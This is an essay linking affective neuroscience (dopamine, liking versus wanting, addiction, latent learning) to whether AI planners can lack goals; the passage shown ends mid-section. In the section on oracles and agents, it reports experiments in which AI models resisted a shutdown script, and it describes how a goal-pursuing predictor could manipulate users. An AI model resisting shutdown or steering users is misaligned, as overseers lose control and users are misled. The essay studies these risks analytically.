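# Can a capable planner lack wanting? Evidence from affective neuroscience and AI design

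## What it means for a planner to want something

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a specified outcome. People usually want the outcomes they plan for, but researchers in two fields have reasons to ask whether planning requires wanting. Neuroscientists find that drugs and brain injuries can change what an animal or a person pursues while leaving pleasure or knowledge largely intact. Some AI researchers hope to build systems that supply plans, predictions or answers without pursuing goals of their own, because the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that it pursues such goals. Much of the disagreement is about what "wanting" means, since psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers use the word in at least four senses.

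### The parts of a route planner

A *planner* is any process that uses a *world-model* to find actions leading to a specified outcome, in the way a phone app finds the fastest drive to a hospital. A world-model is internal knowledge of how states of the world follow from one another and from actions. The app's world-model is a table of roads, junctions and current driving times, from which it can compute that a left turn at the next junction puts the car on Cedar Street, and that Cedar Street leads to the bridge. Its *specified goal* is to reach the hospital entrance in as few minutes as possible. *Search* generates candidate routes, such as over the bridge, round the ring road and through the town centre. *Evaluation* scores each route by its driving time (12, 17 and 24 minutes), and *selection* picks the lowest score.

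At this point the car has not moved. *Initiation* is whatever starts the planning and then the driving. *Persistence* is whatever keeps the journey going, which includes noticing that the bridge has closed, planning again, and stopping only at the hospital. With a phone app, people supply most of both. The user opens the app, the driver pulls out, and if the driver gives up halfway, the app does nothing.

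The goal is a better candidate for "wanting" than the world-model, because the same table of roads would also serve for a trip to the cinema. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) adopts a definition that philosophers and computer scientists have long used, in which a desire represents how things are to end up or ranks the possible outcomes. By that definition, the app has a desire for as long as the query lasts. But so does every other planner, because a specified goal is part of what makes it a planner. The definition therefore rules out a planner without desires before anyone has examined a brain or a machine.

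Holden Karnofsky took the opposite view of the same example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a research group that worked on AI risk. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. Karnofsky split such a program into two steps. The first calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and the second either displays the result or carries out the action. He argued that when the program only displays the result, neither step is an instruction to maximise anything, so describing the program as "wanting" something is a category error.

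That seems right about the app, even though step one does maximise something on paper. The app ranks routes by minutes, but it does not rank its own displays by what the driver will do on seeing them. Suppose the ring road is fastest today, but this driver hates it and ignores any advice to take it unless the alternatives look terrible. A program that chose its displays in order to get the driver to the hospital quickly would have a reason to exaggerate the queue at the bridge. The ordinary app shows the true figures because its calculation does not include the driver's reaction. *Goal pursuit* is selecting outputs or actions because of the outcomes they will bring about, and the app plans without it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for forecasting: a system can predict what agents will do and what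 their actions will cause without choosing its predictions in order to influence events.

Ordinary speech also strongly supports calling initiation and persistence "wanting". People say that a man who knows the way to the gym but never sets off doesn't really want to go.

### Four senses of wanting

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Kent Berridge (2018) uses 'wanting', in quotation marks, for what he and Terry Robinson call *incentive salience*, the motivational pull of a reward or a cue for it. This pull tends to peak briefly when a cue appears, and it draws attention and approach towards the cue. Bodily states such as hunger amplify it. A driver who passes a bakery before breakfast on the way to the hospital feels something like this pull, whether or not they think they should stop. Berridge distinguishes it from *liking*, the pleasure reaction when the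 reward arrives. Some neuroscientists doubt that the two are fundamentally separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's theory that a single specification of a reward accounts both for working to get it and for the emotion on receiving it.

*Cognitive desire* is an explicit preference for an outcome, based on a belief about how good it would be. *The Addict in Us all* gives the examples of wanting to read a certain book or follow a certain career. Such desires respond to reflection in a way that incentive salience does not. A patient driving to hospital for a painful but necessary operation has a cognitive desire to arrive, but arriving may have no incentive salience for them.

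An observer can also judge that a system wants something from its behaviour, without any theory of how it works inside. The online essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* calls this the behaviourist sense of wanting, and applies it to any system that reliably causes one outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program that mates its opponent whatever the opponent plays wants to win in this sense, within the game. A driverless car that runs the app's planner also wants to reach the hospital in this sense if it gets there from anywhere in town, even when roads are closed.

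*Felt desire*, finally, is the conscious experience of wanting. There is direct evidence that wanting involves more than this experience, even though it doesn't seem so from the inside. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a study in which cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine so low that it produced no reported pleasure or arousal and no detectable change in heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons delivered placebo and often insisted that they were sampling the two equally, but they favored the cocaine button. Berridge describes a similar result in people with no addiction. Thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it. After angry faces, they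 poured, drank and were willing to pay less. Their ratings of their own mood did not change.

| Case | Incentive salience | Cognitive desire | Behaviourist wanting | Felt desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app that displays the route | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Driverless car using the same planner | No | No | Yes | No sign of it |
| Driver who dreads the operation but goes | Little or none | Yes | Yes | Little or none |
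| Patient stuck at home, longing to be in hospital | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cocaine user at the low-dose button | Yes | No | Weakly | Not by their own account |

Whether a capable planner can lack wanting therefore depends on which kind of wanting is meant. A planner can easily lack incentive salience, as the route planner on a phone does. It can probably lack felt desire too, since none of the route planner's parts seems to require an experience, although nobody has a test that could settle whether a given machine has one. Whether it can lack cognitive desire depends on how demanding the definition is. A destination in a text field counts as a desire on the thin definition above, but not on one that requires a belief that arriving would be good, which the app lacks.

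The real disagreement is about behaviourist wanting, which means bringing about an outcome despite obstacles. A planner that only displays routes can lack it, but a system that must itself get the car to the hospital, whatever happens on the road, cannot. The essay that introduced the blender goes further and treats skill at long tasks and this kind of wanting as more or less the same thing.

### Oracles, tools and agents

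AI researchers distinguish systems by how much they do themselves. An *oracle* only answers questions, like a machine that replies "take the bridge" when asked aloud for a route. A *tool AI*, such as the phone app, computes and displays options while people choose and act. An *agent*, such as the driverless car, selects actions for the sake of their outcomes and carries them out itself.

These labels describe how a system looks to its user, so they settle less than they appear to. In *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), an oracle counts as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, writes its own intermediate queries, revises its plan and decides when to stop, even if it has no access to anything outside itself and its user only sees an answer. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a system could in theory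 be highly capable without being an agent. But they add that a system that answers questions in a persistent world is an agent of a sort, because its pieces of text are actions. If it aimed to minimise its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to nudge its users towards more predictable questions. Its answers would then be a way to influence events, like the exaggerated queue at the bridge.

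Researchers care whether planners want things mainly because of an argument called *instrumental convergence*, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, and so to avoid shutdown. A car whose goal is to reach a hospital will not get there if someone switches it off on the way. Similar reasoning applies to money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal. If a highly capable system could plan without pursuing goals, the argument would not apply to it, and it might have no reason to resist correction or gather power.

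Thorstad does not think the argument works as it stands. Agents may have many goals, and some, such as respect for what people prefer, could outweigh self-preservation. The step from ordinary shutdown to catastrophe also needs a further premise, because a catastrophe would wreck many goals too. The mathematical versions have a comparable gap. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that policies which maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because a machine that is off has no options left. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that this would lead to the disempowerment of humanity only if agents saw disempowering everyone as necessary for staying on, and that Turner's group offers this connection largely as a conjecture.

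There is some experimental evidence, but it is easy to read too much into it. Thorstad summarises a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added a request to comply to the prompt, the rate fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour. The models were probably trying to continue the maths, with staying switched on incidental to that. This still fits the argument that a system with a task to finish can resist shutdown without being given a survival instinct.

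### Dopamine, prediction errors and two ways of choosing

The *prefrontal cortex*, behind the forehead, helps hold goals in mind and compare courses of action. The *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep below the cortex, help select and start actions. Their main input region is the *striatum*, whose lower front part contains the *nucleus accumbens*. *Dopamine* is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release into these areas. Berridge's account of incentive salience centres on the dopamine pathway that runs from the ventral tegmentum, a midbrain site, to the nucleus accumbens and also branches to parts of the prefrontal cortex.

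Functions that are separate in the route planner can depend on the same chemical messenger in the brain. *Dopamine and Acetylcholine in the Striatum*, a review of how the two messengers interact, describes roles for dopamine in working memory, evaluating expected outcomes, selecting actions and initiating movement. A drug that blocks dopamine may therefore disturb several of these functions at once, and a rat that stops pressing a lever after receiving it may have lost its motivation, its memory for the task or its ability to start moving.

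Dopamine also has a role in learning. A *reward prediction error* is the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. In the standard formula,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value expected in the present state, r is the reward that arrives, V(s′) is the value expected from the next state, and γ discounts the future. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, retell how Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched this quantity to recordings from monkeys in the 1990s. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change when a fully expected reward arrived. The match was striking, and many laboratories have replicated it. It is also incomplete. Many dopamine neurons do nothing of the sort,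 and in 2013 researchers found dopamine in the nucleus accumbens ramping up as animals approached a reward they fully expected, which the basic theory does not predict and which looks more like motivation. So the same chemical serves one theory as a teaching signal and another as a source of pull, and it may well do both jobs.

A learner can use prediction errors without any map. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain the difference with a drive to work. A *model-based* chooser knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way. A *model-free* chooser has merely learned that turning left here is good. The model-free chooser keeps a stored value Q for each action and shifts it, after each trip, by a fraction α of the prediction error:

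Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose a driver goes to the hospital every morning, and each minute of the trip counts as a reward of −1. The driver has a stored value of −12 for turning left, over the bridge, and −17 for turning right, round the ring road. One day the bridge closes, and the trip by the left turn takes 30 minutes, so the error is −18. With α at 0.2, the stored value of turning left falls to −15.6. This is still better than −17, so the driver turns left again the next morning. The second bad trip lowers the value to about −18.5, and on the third day the driver turns right. A model-based driver who heard about the closure on the radio would have turned right on the first day.

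The model-based calculation looks like this:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)],

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and R says how good the transition is. In other words, T is the world-model and R is the value. They are separate terms, and one can change R from "minutes to the hospital" to "minutes to the cinema" without touching T. That is the cleanest sense in which knowledge and goal come apart in a planner. The equation does not work without some R, however, and is silent about where R comes from. In the app a user supplies it. In an animal, as *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes, it depends on the animal's motivations: water is worth more to the thirsty.

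People use both model-free and model-based learning. In the usual laboratory test, choosing left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and a yellow one otherwise, and choosing right does the reverse. A second choice then wins either money or nothing. Suppose a player chooses left, lands on yellow and wins. A model-free learner will now favour left because that choice came before the win, while a model-based learner will favour right because it usually leads to yellow. Human players show a mixture of the two patterns. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) found that the signal in the lower striatum, which was expected to be purely model-free, reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* (Wunderlich,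 Smittenaar and Dolan, 2012) found that raising people's dopamine levels made them plan more. This is evidence against any simple division in which the cortex plans and dopamine only produces wanting. Morris and Cushman add that the distinction between the two methods is a matter of degree.

### What a double dissociation can prove

Much of the case for separate parts rests on patients who have lost one ability and kept another. A single case of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lost ability may just have been the harder one. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, a 2010 paper on the logic of such cases, quotes an old example from Karl Lashley's work with rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disrupted how the rats ran a complex maze, while losses of up to 50% didn't affect how they ran a simple one, yet nobody would infer that rats have separate brain systems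 for complex and simple mazes.

In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, the *double dissociation*. One patient does well on task I and badly on task II, and a second patient, with damage somewhere else, does the opposite. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. For the trip to the hospital, one patient would be able to describe the route perfectly but never set out, and another would set out eagerly but get lost.

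*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof that can be applied to such a pair. Suppose that knowing the way and setting out both depended on a single quantity, such as general brain health, and that more of it never made either score worse. The eager patient sets out more readily, so must have more of it than the knowledgeable patient. But the knowledgeable patient knows the way better, so must have more of it than the eager one. That is a contradiction, so such a pair rules out a single quantity of this kind. The proof concerns one set of people under two experimental conditions, and applying it to two patients means assuming that brain health and performance are related in the same way in both.

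The pair does not establish that the brain has one part for knowing and another for setting out. Davies calls the inference to separate components an inference to the best explanation, so a rival explanation may turn out to be better. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also emerge from damage to distributed networks that have no separable components in any strong sense. According to Davies, the inference also assumes that the mind has somewhat independent components to begin with, that injury removes components without adding new ones, and that healthy people share the same basic layout.

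Evidence from brain injuries has another limit that matters for anyone who hopes to build a planner that wants nothing. Injuries show what an adult brain can still do after a loss. The patient who can describe the way to the hospital but never sets out learned the streets years earlier, very likely by going to places he wanted to reach. His case would show that knowledge can remain after motivation is lost, but not whether he could have acquired that knowledge without motivation.

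## Pleasure and pursuit come apart in the brain

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs stop working for food, and Roy Wise proposed that this was because they no longer enjoyed eating. Berridge believed this too, until his own experiments showed that a rat can enjoy sugar yet do nothing to get it. Other experiments showed that animals can pursue things harder without enjoying them more, and can even pursue things that hurt them. Wise later withdrew his hypothesis.

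### Measuring pleasure without measuring pursuit

The usual measures of reward cannot separate pleasure from pursuit. How much a rat eats, which of two foods it chooses and how often it presses a lever are all measures of pursuit, from which experimenters infer enjoyment. In the *taste reactivity* test, the rat doesn't have to seek the food. The experimenter pumps a millilitre of solution into the rat's mouth over a minute, through a thin tube implanted in its cheek, and films the mouth from below through a transparent floor. Sugar water makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws. Bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head and rub its chin. Observers count these reactions in slow-motion playback. Human babies make distinct faces at sweet and bitter tastes on their first day of life, and apes and monkeys make similar ones, which is partly why researchers treat a rat's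 tongue movements as a sign of pleasure.

In an intact rat, these reactions to taste are not merely reflexes but reflect an evaluation that involves the forebrain. If the rat falls ill after tasting something sweet, it gapes at that taste the next time. A rat whose brainstem has been disconnected from its forebrain still reacts to tastes, but it never learns to gape at the sweet one. These findings don't show whether a rat feels pleasure, and the technical term "liking" is used without implying that it does or doesn't.

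The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes "hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens, the prefrontal cortex and the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output. Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Opioids and endocannabinoids, the brain's own versions of heroin and marijuana, amplify pleasure there. Activating a hotspot can double or triple the reactions to a sweet taste, but activating dopamine does not have this effect.

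Researchers measure incentive salience in other ways, such as how readily an animal sets off toward a reward, how directly it runs there and how hard it works to get it. They can also present a food cue while a rat is pressing a lever and count the extra presses, or see whether the rat approaches the cue even when the food arrives elsewhere.

### Rats and mice without dopamine

Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine starve to death unless someone feeds them, even when food is within reach. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested whether such rats still like the taste of food. They injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons, at a point where the fibres to the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum run close together. Ten control rats got the injection without the poison. The researchers fed the poisoned rats by stomach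 tube and put fresh chow and baby cereal in their cages every day. Two rats died, four began to eat and left the study, and twelve refused all food until the first experiment ended, 17 days after surgery. Only those twelve count in the results, because the researchers were testing for liking in rats that had lost wanting.

The twelve poisoned rats reacted to sugar as often as the controls did, reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one, and gaped at quinine as much as the controls did. In a second experiment, eight poisoned rats tasted a new sweet drink and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings they gaped at the drink, as the controls did, so their forebrains were still evaluating tastes and learning from experience. In a third experiment, diazepam (Valium), which makes food more palatable to normal rats, increased the pleasure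 reactions of seven poisoned rats that had not fed themselves for four weeks.

The rats were also capable of eating. They licked and moved their paws normally when sugar entered their mouths, and in other studies rats with this damage groomed themselves at least as much as healthy ones.

The dopamine losses in the 1998 paper were smaller than later summaries suggest. Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review describes rats with losses of 98–99% in both the accumbens and the rest of the striatum, but in the 1998 paper only three rats had confirmed losses above 99% in both areas. As a group, the twelve rats had lost 74% in the accumbens and 90% in the rest of the striatum. Diazepam roughly tripled the pleasure reactions of the three worst-affected rats, from about 5 to 14, but with so few animals the change was not statistically significant. Still, the data show no sign of lost pleasure. The eight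 rats with the greatest striatal losses made more pleasure reactions to sugar than the controls did (5.9 against 3.3).

Poison can leave a little dopamine behind, so a genetic version of the experiment gives clearer evidence. Cannon and Palmiter, in *Reward without dopamine* (2003), recorded licking in mice engineered to produce no dopamine. The mice preferred both sugar water and saccharin solution to plain water. Young mice that had never eaten with dopamine in their brains had the same preferences, so they were not just remembering food that dopamine had once made attractive. But these mice began bouts of licking less often than normal mice and took fewer licks in total.

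This result doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the theory, because choosing sugar over water is a kind of pursuit, and these mice did it without dopamine. They lacked readiness to begin, and they did worse when food was harder to get. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (2006), Robinson (a different Robinson), Rainwater and colleagues gave such mice caffeine to get them moving and eating, but the mice still showed no preference for a lever that delivered food over one that did nothing. With L-dopa, a drug that restores dopamine, they learned the task as well as normal mice. It is hard to tell from this whether the caffeinated mice had failed to learn which lever worked or were not drawn to it, though other experiments show that mice can learn a maze without dopamine.

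### More dopamine, more pursuit, no more pleasure

Neurons use a transporter protein to reabsorb the dopamine they release. Mice with a tenth of the usual amount of this protein have 70% more dopamine in their synapses. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), Susana Peciña and colleagues compared these mutants with normal mice on a 75-centimetre runway with a piece of Froot Loops cereal at the end.

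The mutants left the start box and reached the cereal sooner than the normal mice, though both groups moved at the same speed while running. The normal mice took longer because they paused about 15 times per trial, compared with about once for the mutants, and turned back 12.5 times, compared with 2.5. The mutants also ate 21% more ordinary chow in their home cages. Yet when they drank sugar water, they made no more pleasure reactions than normal mice, and at the sweetest concentration they made fewer.

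The normal mice caught up after a few more sessions, so the mutants may simply have learned the runway faster. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) makes it less likely that faster learning explains the whole effect. In that study, mice were trained before their dopamine was raised, and they still worked harder at tasks they already knew. A further complication is that Rui Costa, Ranier Gutierrez and colleagues (2007), in *Dopamine levels modulate the updating of tastant values*, found that mice with no transporter at all developed a stronger bias towards sugar than their littermates. But their task used a drinking bottle, not facial reactions, so the mice may have been more drawn to the sugar without enjoying it more.

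Electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a region that dopamine fibres pass through, can make a rat eat avidly. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that the stimulation did not increase the rat's pleasure reactions to food and, if anything, increased its signs of disgust. In the most extreme case in Robinson and Berridge's review, rats sought out a rod that gave them a mildly painful shock. A normal rat touches the rod once or twice and then keeps away. When experimenters stimulated a rat's amygdala each time it met the rod, the rat touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When they paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued whichever one it had accompanied and ignored the other.

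The dopamine experiments supply only half of a double dissociation by Teuber's standard. Lowering or raising dopamine changes pursuit but leaves pleasure largely unchanged. There is less evidence for the other half, in which something changes pleasure but not pursuit. Morphine and diazepam normally make rats both enjoy food more and eat more, and damage to the ventral pallidum makes them both dislike sweet food and stop eating. However, in *Liking versus Wanting*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers cites work by Berridge and Morten Kringelbach in which suppressing a pleasure site reduced animals' liking without changing how much they ate. The dopamine half matters more for the question about planners, because a planner that felt no pleasure could still pursue things.

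### Addiction and Parkinson's disease

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these findings in 1993. According to their *incentive-sensitization* theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems over-react to the drug and its cues for months or years. Since dopamine produces desire rather than pleasure, these people want the drug more and more without liking it more. This would explain why people relapse long after their withdrawal symptoms have gone. The theory is meant to apply only to vulnerable people, since most people who try even heroin do not become addicted (25–40% do, according to the review).

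The theory does not require liking to fall, although some critics thought it did because a figure in the original paper showed liking falling. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

Parkinson's disease comes closer to an experiment because it destroys dopamine neurons. Patients who have become apathetic about rewards still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them develop strong new urges, which can become compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Other patients crave their L-dopa, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions, although they do not necessarily like the drug more than other patients.

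The main rival theory, which George Koob and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, holds that addicted people take drugs chiefly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge reply that cocaine is highly addictive even though withdrawal from it can be fairly mild and short. Other researchers think addiction is mainly habit, but habits are bad at solving new problems, and someone who has to find money, a dealer and a deal every day faces new problems constantly. The pull of a drug can evidently lead people to plan how to get it, even when they sincerely want to quit.

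The brain scans are harder to interpret because some show a dulled dopamine response in addicted people, the opposite of what sensitization predicts. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use may cause the dulling, and that people do not expect drugs in a laboratory. Such expectations can affect craving. Flight attendants who smoke typically have no cravings for most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as the landing approaches. This reply is plausible but convenient, because it protects the theory from many of the scans that count against it. The case for it is better when the same people respond more strongly in a different setting, and studies that let cocaine users prepare the drug with their own equipment do find the sensitized response.

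### Effort for money that people could not report

Opioid users behaved much like the cocaine users who favoured a button they called a placebo. They worked for a dose of morphine that they said had no effect, but would not work for a real placebo. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues found something similar with money in *How the brain translates money into force* (2007). They scanned the brains of people squeezing a handgrip for cash, and varied both the sum at stake and whether participants could report it. People squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not say how much they were playing for, and this effect was associated with activity in a region of the basal forebrain.

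Related experiments support this. In *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion*, Takarada and Nozaki (2018) showed people words about effort, each followed by a clearly visible positive word. This made them squeeze faster and harder, whether the effort words were barely or fully visible. In *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements*, Hinze, Uslu and colleagues (2021) note that several earlier studies had found effects of unconscious rewards on both mental and physical tasks.

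Participants in the money experiment did not know the stake, but they may well have felt themselves trying harder. The drug results are stronger evidence of wanting without awareness because the users denied having any preference, although people can also fail to report a faint feeling. The experiments show that how hard someone pursues a reward can change without any change in what they can report about the reward, so someone who feels no desire for it may still want it.

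### What dopamine does instead

Most researchers who study emotion in the brain no longer think dopamine is the chemical of pleasure, but they have not agreed on what it does instead.

On the prediction-error view, dopamine is a teaching signal, and a cue triggers it because the cue predicts food. On Berridge's view, the cue triggers dopamine because the cue itself has become attractive. Differences between rats make it possible to test this. When a cue for food appears, *sign-trackers* approach the cue, while *goal-trackers* go to where the food will arrive. Both have learned that the cue predicts food. According to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, the dopamine response shifts from the food to the cue in sign-trackers, as prediction-error theory predicts, but stays with the food in goal-trackers. Blocking dopamine prevents rats from acquiring sign-tracking but not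 goal-tracking. This is good evidence that animals can learn what predicts food without a standard dopamine teaching signal. A defender of the prediction-error view could still say that goal-trackers learn by building a model of the situation, while dopamine teaches sign-trackers.

John Salamone has long argued that dopamine mainly affects effort. In a typical experiment, a rat can press a lever repeatedly for food it prefers, or eat ordinary chow from a dish without working for it. Lowering dopamine in the nucleus accumbens makes rats switch from the lever to the chow. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, another 2026 review, describes the same shift in mazes where a barrier stands in front of the larger reward. Raising dopamine has the opposite effect, so Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* that dopamine controls effort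 in both directions. *Putting desire on a budget* reports that in Salamone's experiments, changes in dopamine did not alter which food the animals preferred when neither took much work to get.

That last result is a problem for the simplest form of incentive salience, since less dopamine ought to weaken the pull of the better food even when it is free. The effort account does not easily explain why the poisoned rats of 1998 ignored baby cereal that took almost no effort to eat, although they had lost dopamine throughout the striatum, not only in the accumbens. Another problem for the effort account is that dopamine neurons do not seem to respond much to effort. Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, argue that dopamine mainly reflects future reward and is less sensitive to the effort needed to get it. Dopamine could still help an animal make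 an effort without measuring how much is needed.

Yael Niv and colleagues proposed a model of *vigour*, meaning how quickly an animal acts, which *Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Instrumental Learning* summarises. In its simplest form, an action that takes time τ has two costs. Hurrying is tiring, which costs C/τ, and every second spent on the action is a second not spent earning other rewards, which costs R̄τ, where R̄ is the average rate of reward. The total is lowest when

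τ = √(C/R̄).

If rewards become four times as frequent, the animal should act twice as fast. On this account, dopamine in the striatum signals the average reward rate, R̄, so an animal with too little dopamine behaves as if rewards were scarce and it had no reason to hurry. This fits both the mice that rarely began to drink and the mutants that did not dawdle. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (2026) provides some support in people. It found that the vigour of their reaching movements reflected both the reward they had learned to expect and the prediction error when the actual reward differed.

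Dopamine's roles in learning and effort may not be separate. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, a 2026 drug study, suggests that dopamine adjusts how people learn from an action according to how much effort it takes. None of these accounts restores the link between dopamine and pleasure, however, and under most of them an animal that loses dopamine should do less to get things it still likes.

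Rolls objects in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that wanting normally works through the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or disorders such as addiction. He is right that most of the evidence for a separation comes from such cases. The two usually go together in a healthy animal, and a theory of ordinary motivation should reflect that. But interference is a good way to test whether two functions can separate at all.

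### Whether "wanting" is wanting

Carruthers accepts the dissociation but objects to the name "wanting," because he thinks its technical sense only partly overlaps with the ordinary one. When people long for something, they see it as good, and Carruthers thinks this longing is closer to liking. But an addict can go to great lengths to get a drug while seeing nothing good in it. He also gives the example of a bored person playing yet another game of solitaire after deciding to go back to work. His paper is a draft that he decided not to revise after a reviewer pointed out its overlap with work by Richard Holton and Berridge.

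He thinks "wantings" are not habits, because an addict who cannot inject a drug will happily snort it and gets upset when there is none, whereas people can usually interrupt a habit without distress. He also thinks they are unlike the sudden urge to run from a bear, because addicts make elaborate plans. He concludes that a "wanting" is a goal or an intention that the brain's reward system creates directly, without predicting that the outcome will be good. On this view, people acquire a goal either by imagining the options and liking one of them, or because the reward system creates it directly.

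If this is right, incentive salience is one way a planner gets its destination. The phone app gets its destination from the user and the addict gets one from the reward system, and neither planner has to judge that arriving would be good. But intentions are normally steadier than incentive salience, which comes and goes with cues and hunger. Someone who intends to go hiking on Saturday intends it all week. Incentive salience therefore looks more like something that produces goals than like a goal itself.

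Carruthers's point about the word still holds despite this objection. An animal can lose most of its "wanting" and keep preferences that people would ordinarily call wanting one thing more than another. For example, Cannon and Palmiter's mice rarely started drinking but still preferred the sugar.

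## Learning how the world works without a motive to use it

Cannon and Palmiter's mice preferred the sugar, so they must somehow have learned which spout it came from. A planner depends on this kind of knowledge, and if animals could learn only what helped them get something they already wanted, a planner without wants would lack the knowledge it needs to plan. Experiments since 1930 suggest that animals learn a good deal before they have any use for it, but that they often need some motive to get into a position to learn it.

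### A maze with no food in it

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which rats ran a maze once a day. All the rats were hungry, according to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, but only some found food at the end. One group found it every day, another never did, and a third first found it on day 11. Until then the third group had been slow and had kept making wrong turns. On day 12 their errors dropped suddenly, and according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* they did as well from then on as the rats that had found food from the start. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food but did not use it until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

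A purely model-free learner could not have changed its behavior so quickly. Suppose the maze has ten turns and the rat uses the same stored-value rule that the driver used on the way to the hospital. For ten days there is no reward, so every prediction error is zero and every stored value stays at zero. When the rat finds food on day 11, only the value of the last turn before the goal box rises. On day 12, that new value raises the value of the turn before it. At one turn per trip, the rat learns nothing about the first turn until day 20. A more elaborate rule could credit the whole route at once, but it would credit whatever route the rat took on day 11, including the dead ends.

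A model-based learner does not have this difficulty, because it learns T, the world-model, during ten days of wandering, and a single meal then changes R, the value. Tolman later wrote of "cognitive maps" in rats and men. Readers usually take the phrase to mean representations inside the head, but Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reads later psychology back into Tolman's text. The day-12 result is a problem for the simple model-free rule on either reading.

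Still, these rats had motives. They were hungry throughout, and something kept them moving, whether a search for food, curiosity or a wish to get out. The experiment shows that a rat can learn its way around a place before it has found anything it wants there, but it doesn't show that a rat with no wants could do the same.

### Linking events that do not matter yet

In *sensory preconditioning*, the experimenter presents two unimportant events, one after the other, and later makes one of them important. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, 14 rats learned that cue A came before cue B and that cue C came before cue D. No food arrived during this stage, and the rats showed no particular interest in the food cup. Then food began to follow B but not D. When the rats next encountered A and C, they went to the food cup more often for A, even though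 food had never followed it. To do this, they had to combine "B leads to food" with "A leads to B", which they had learned when it was worth nothing to them.

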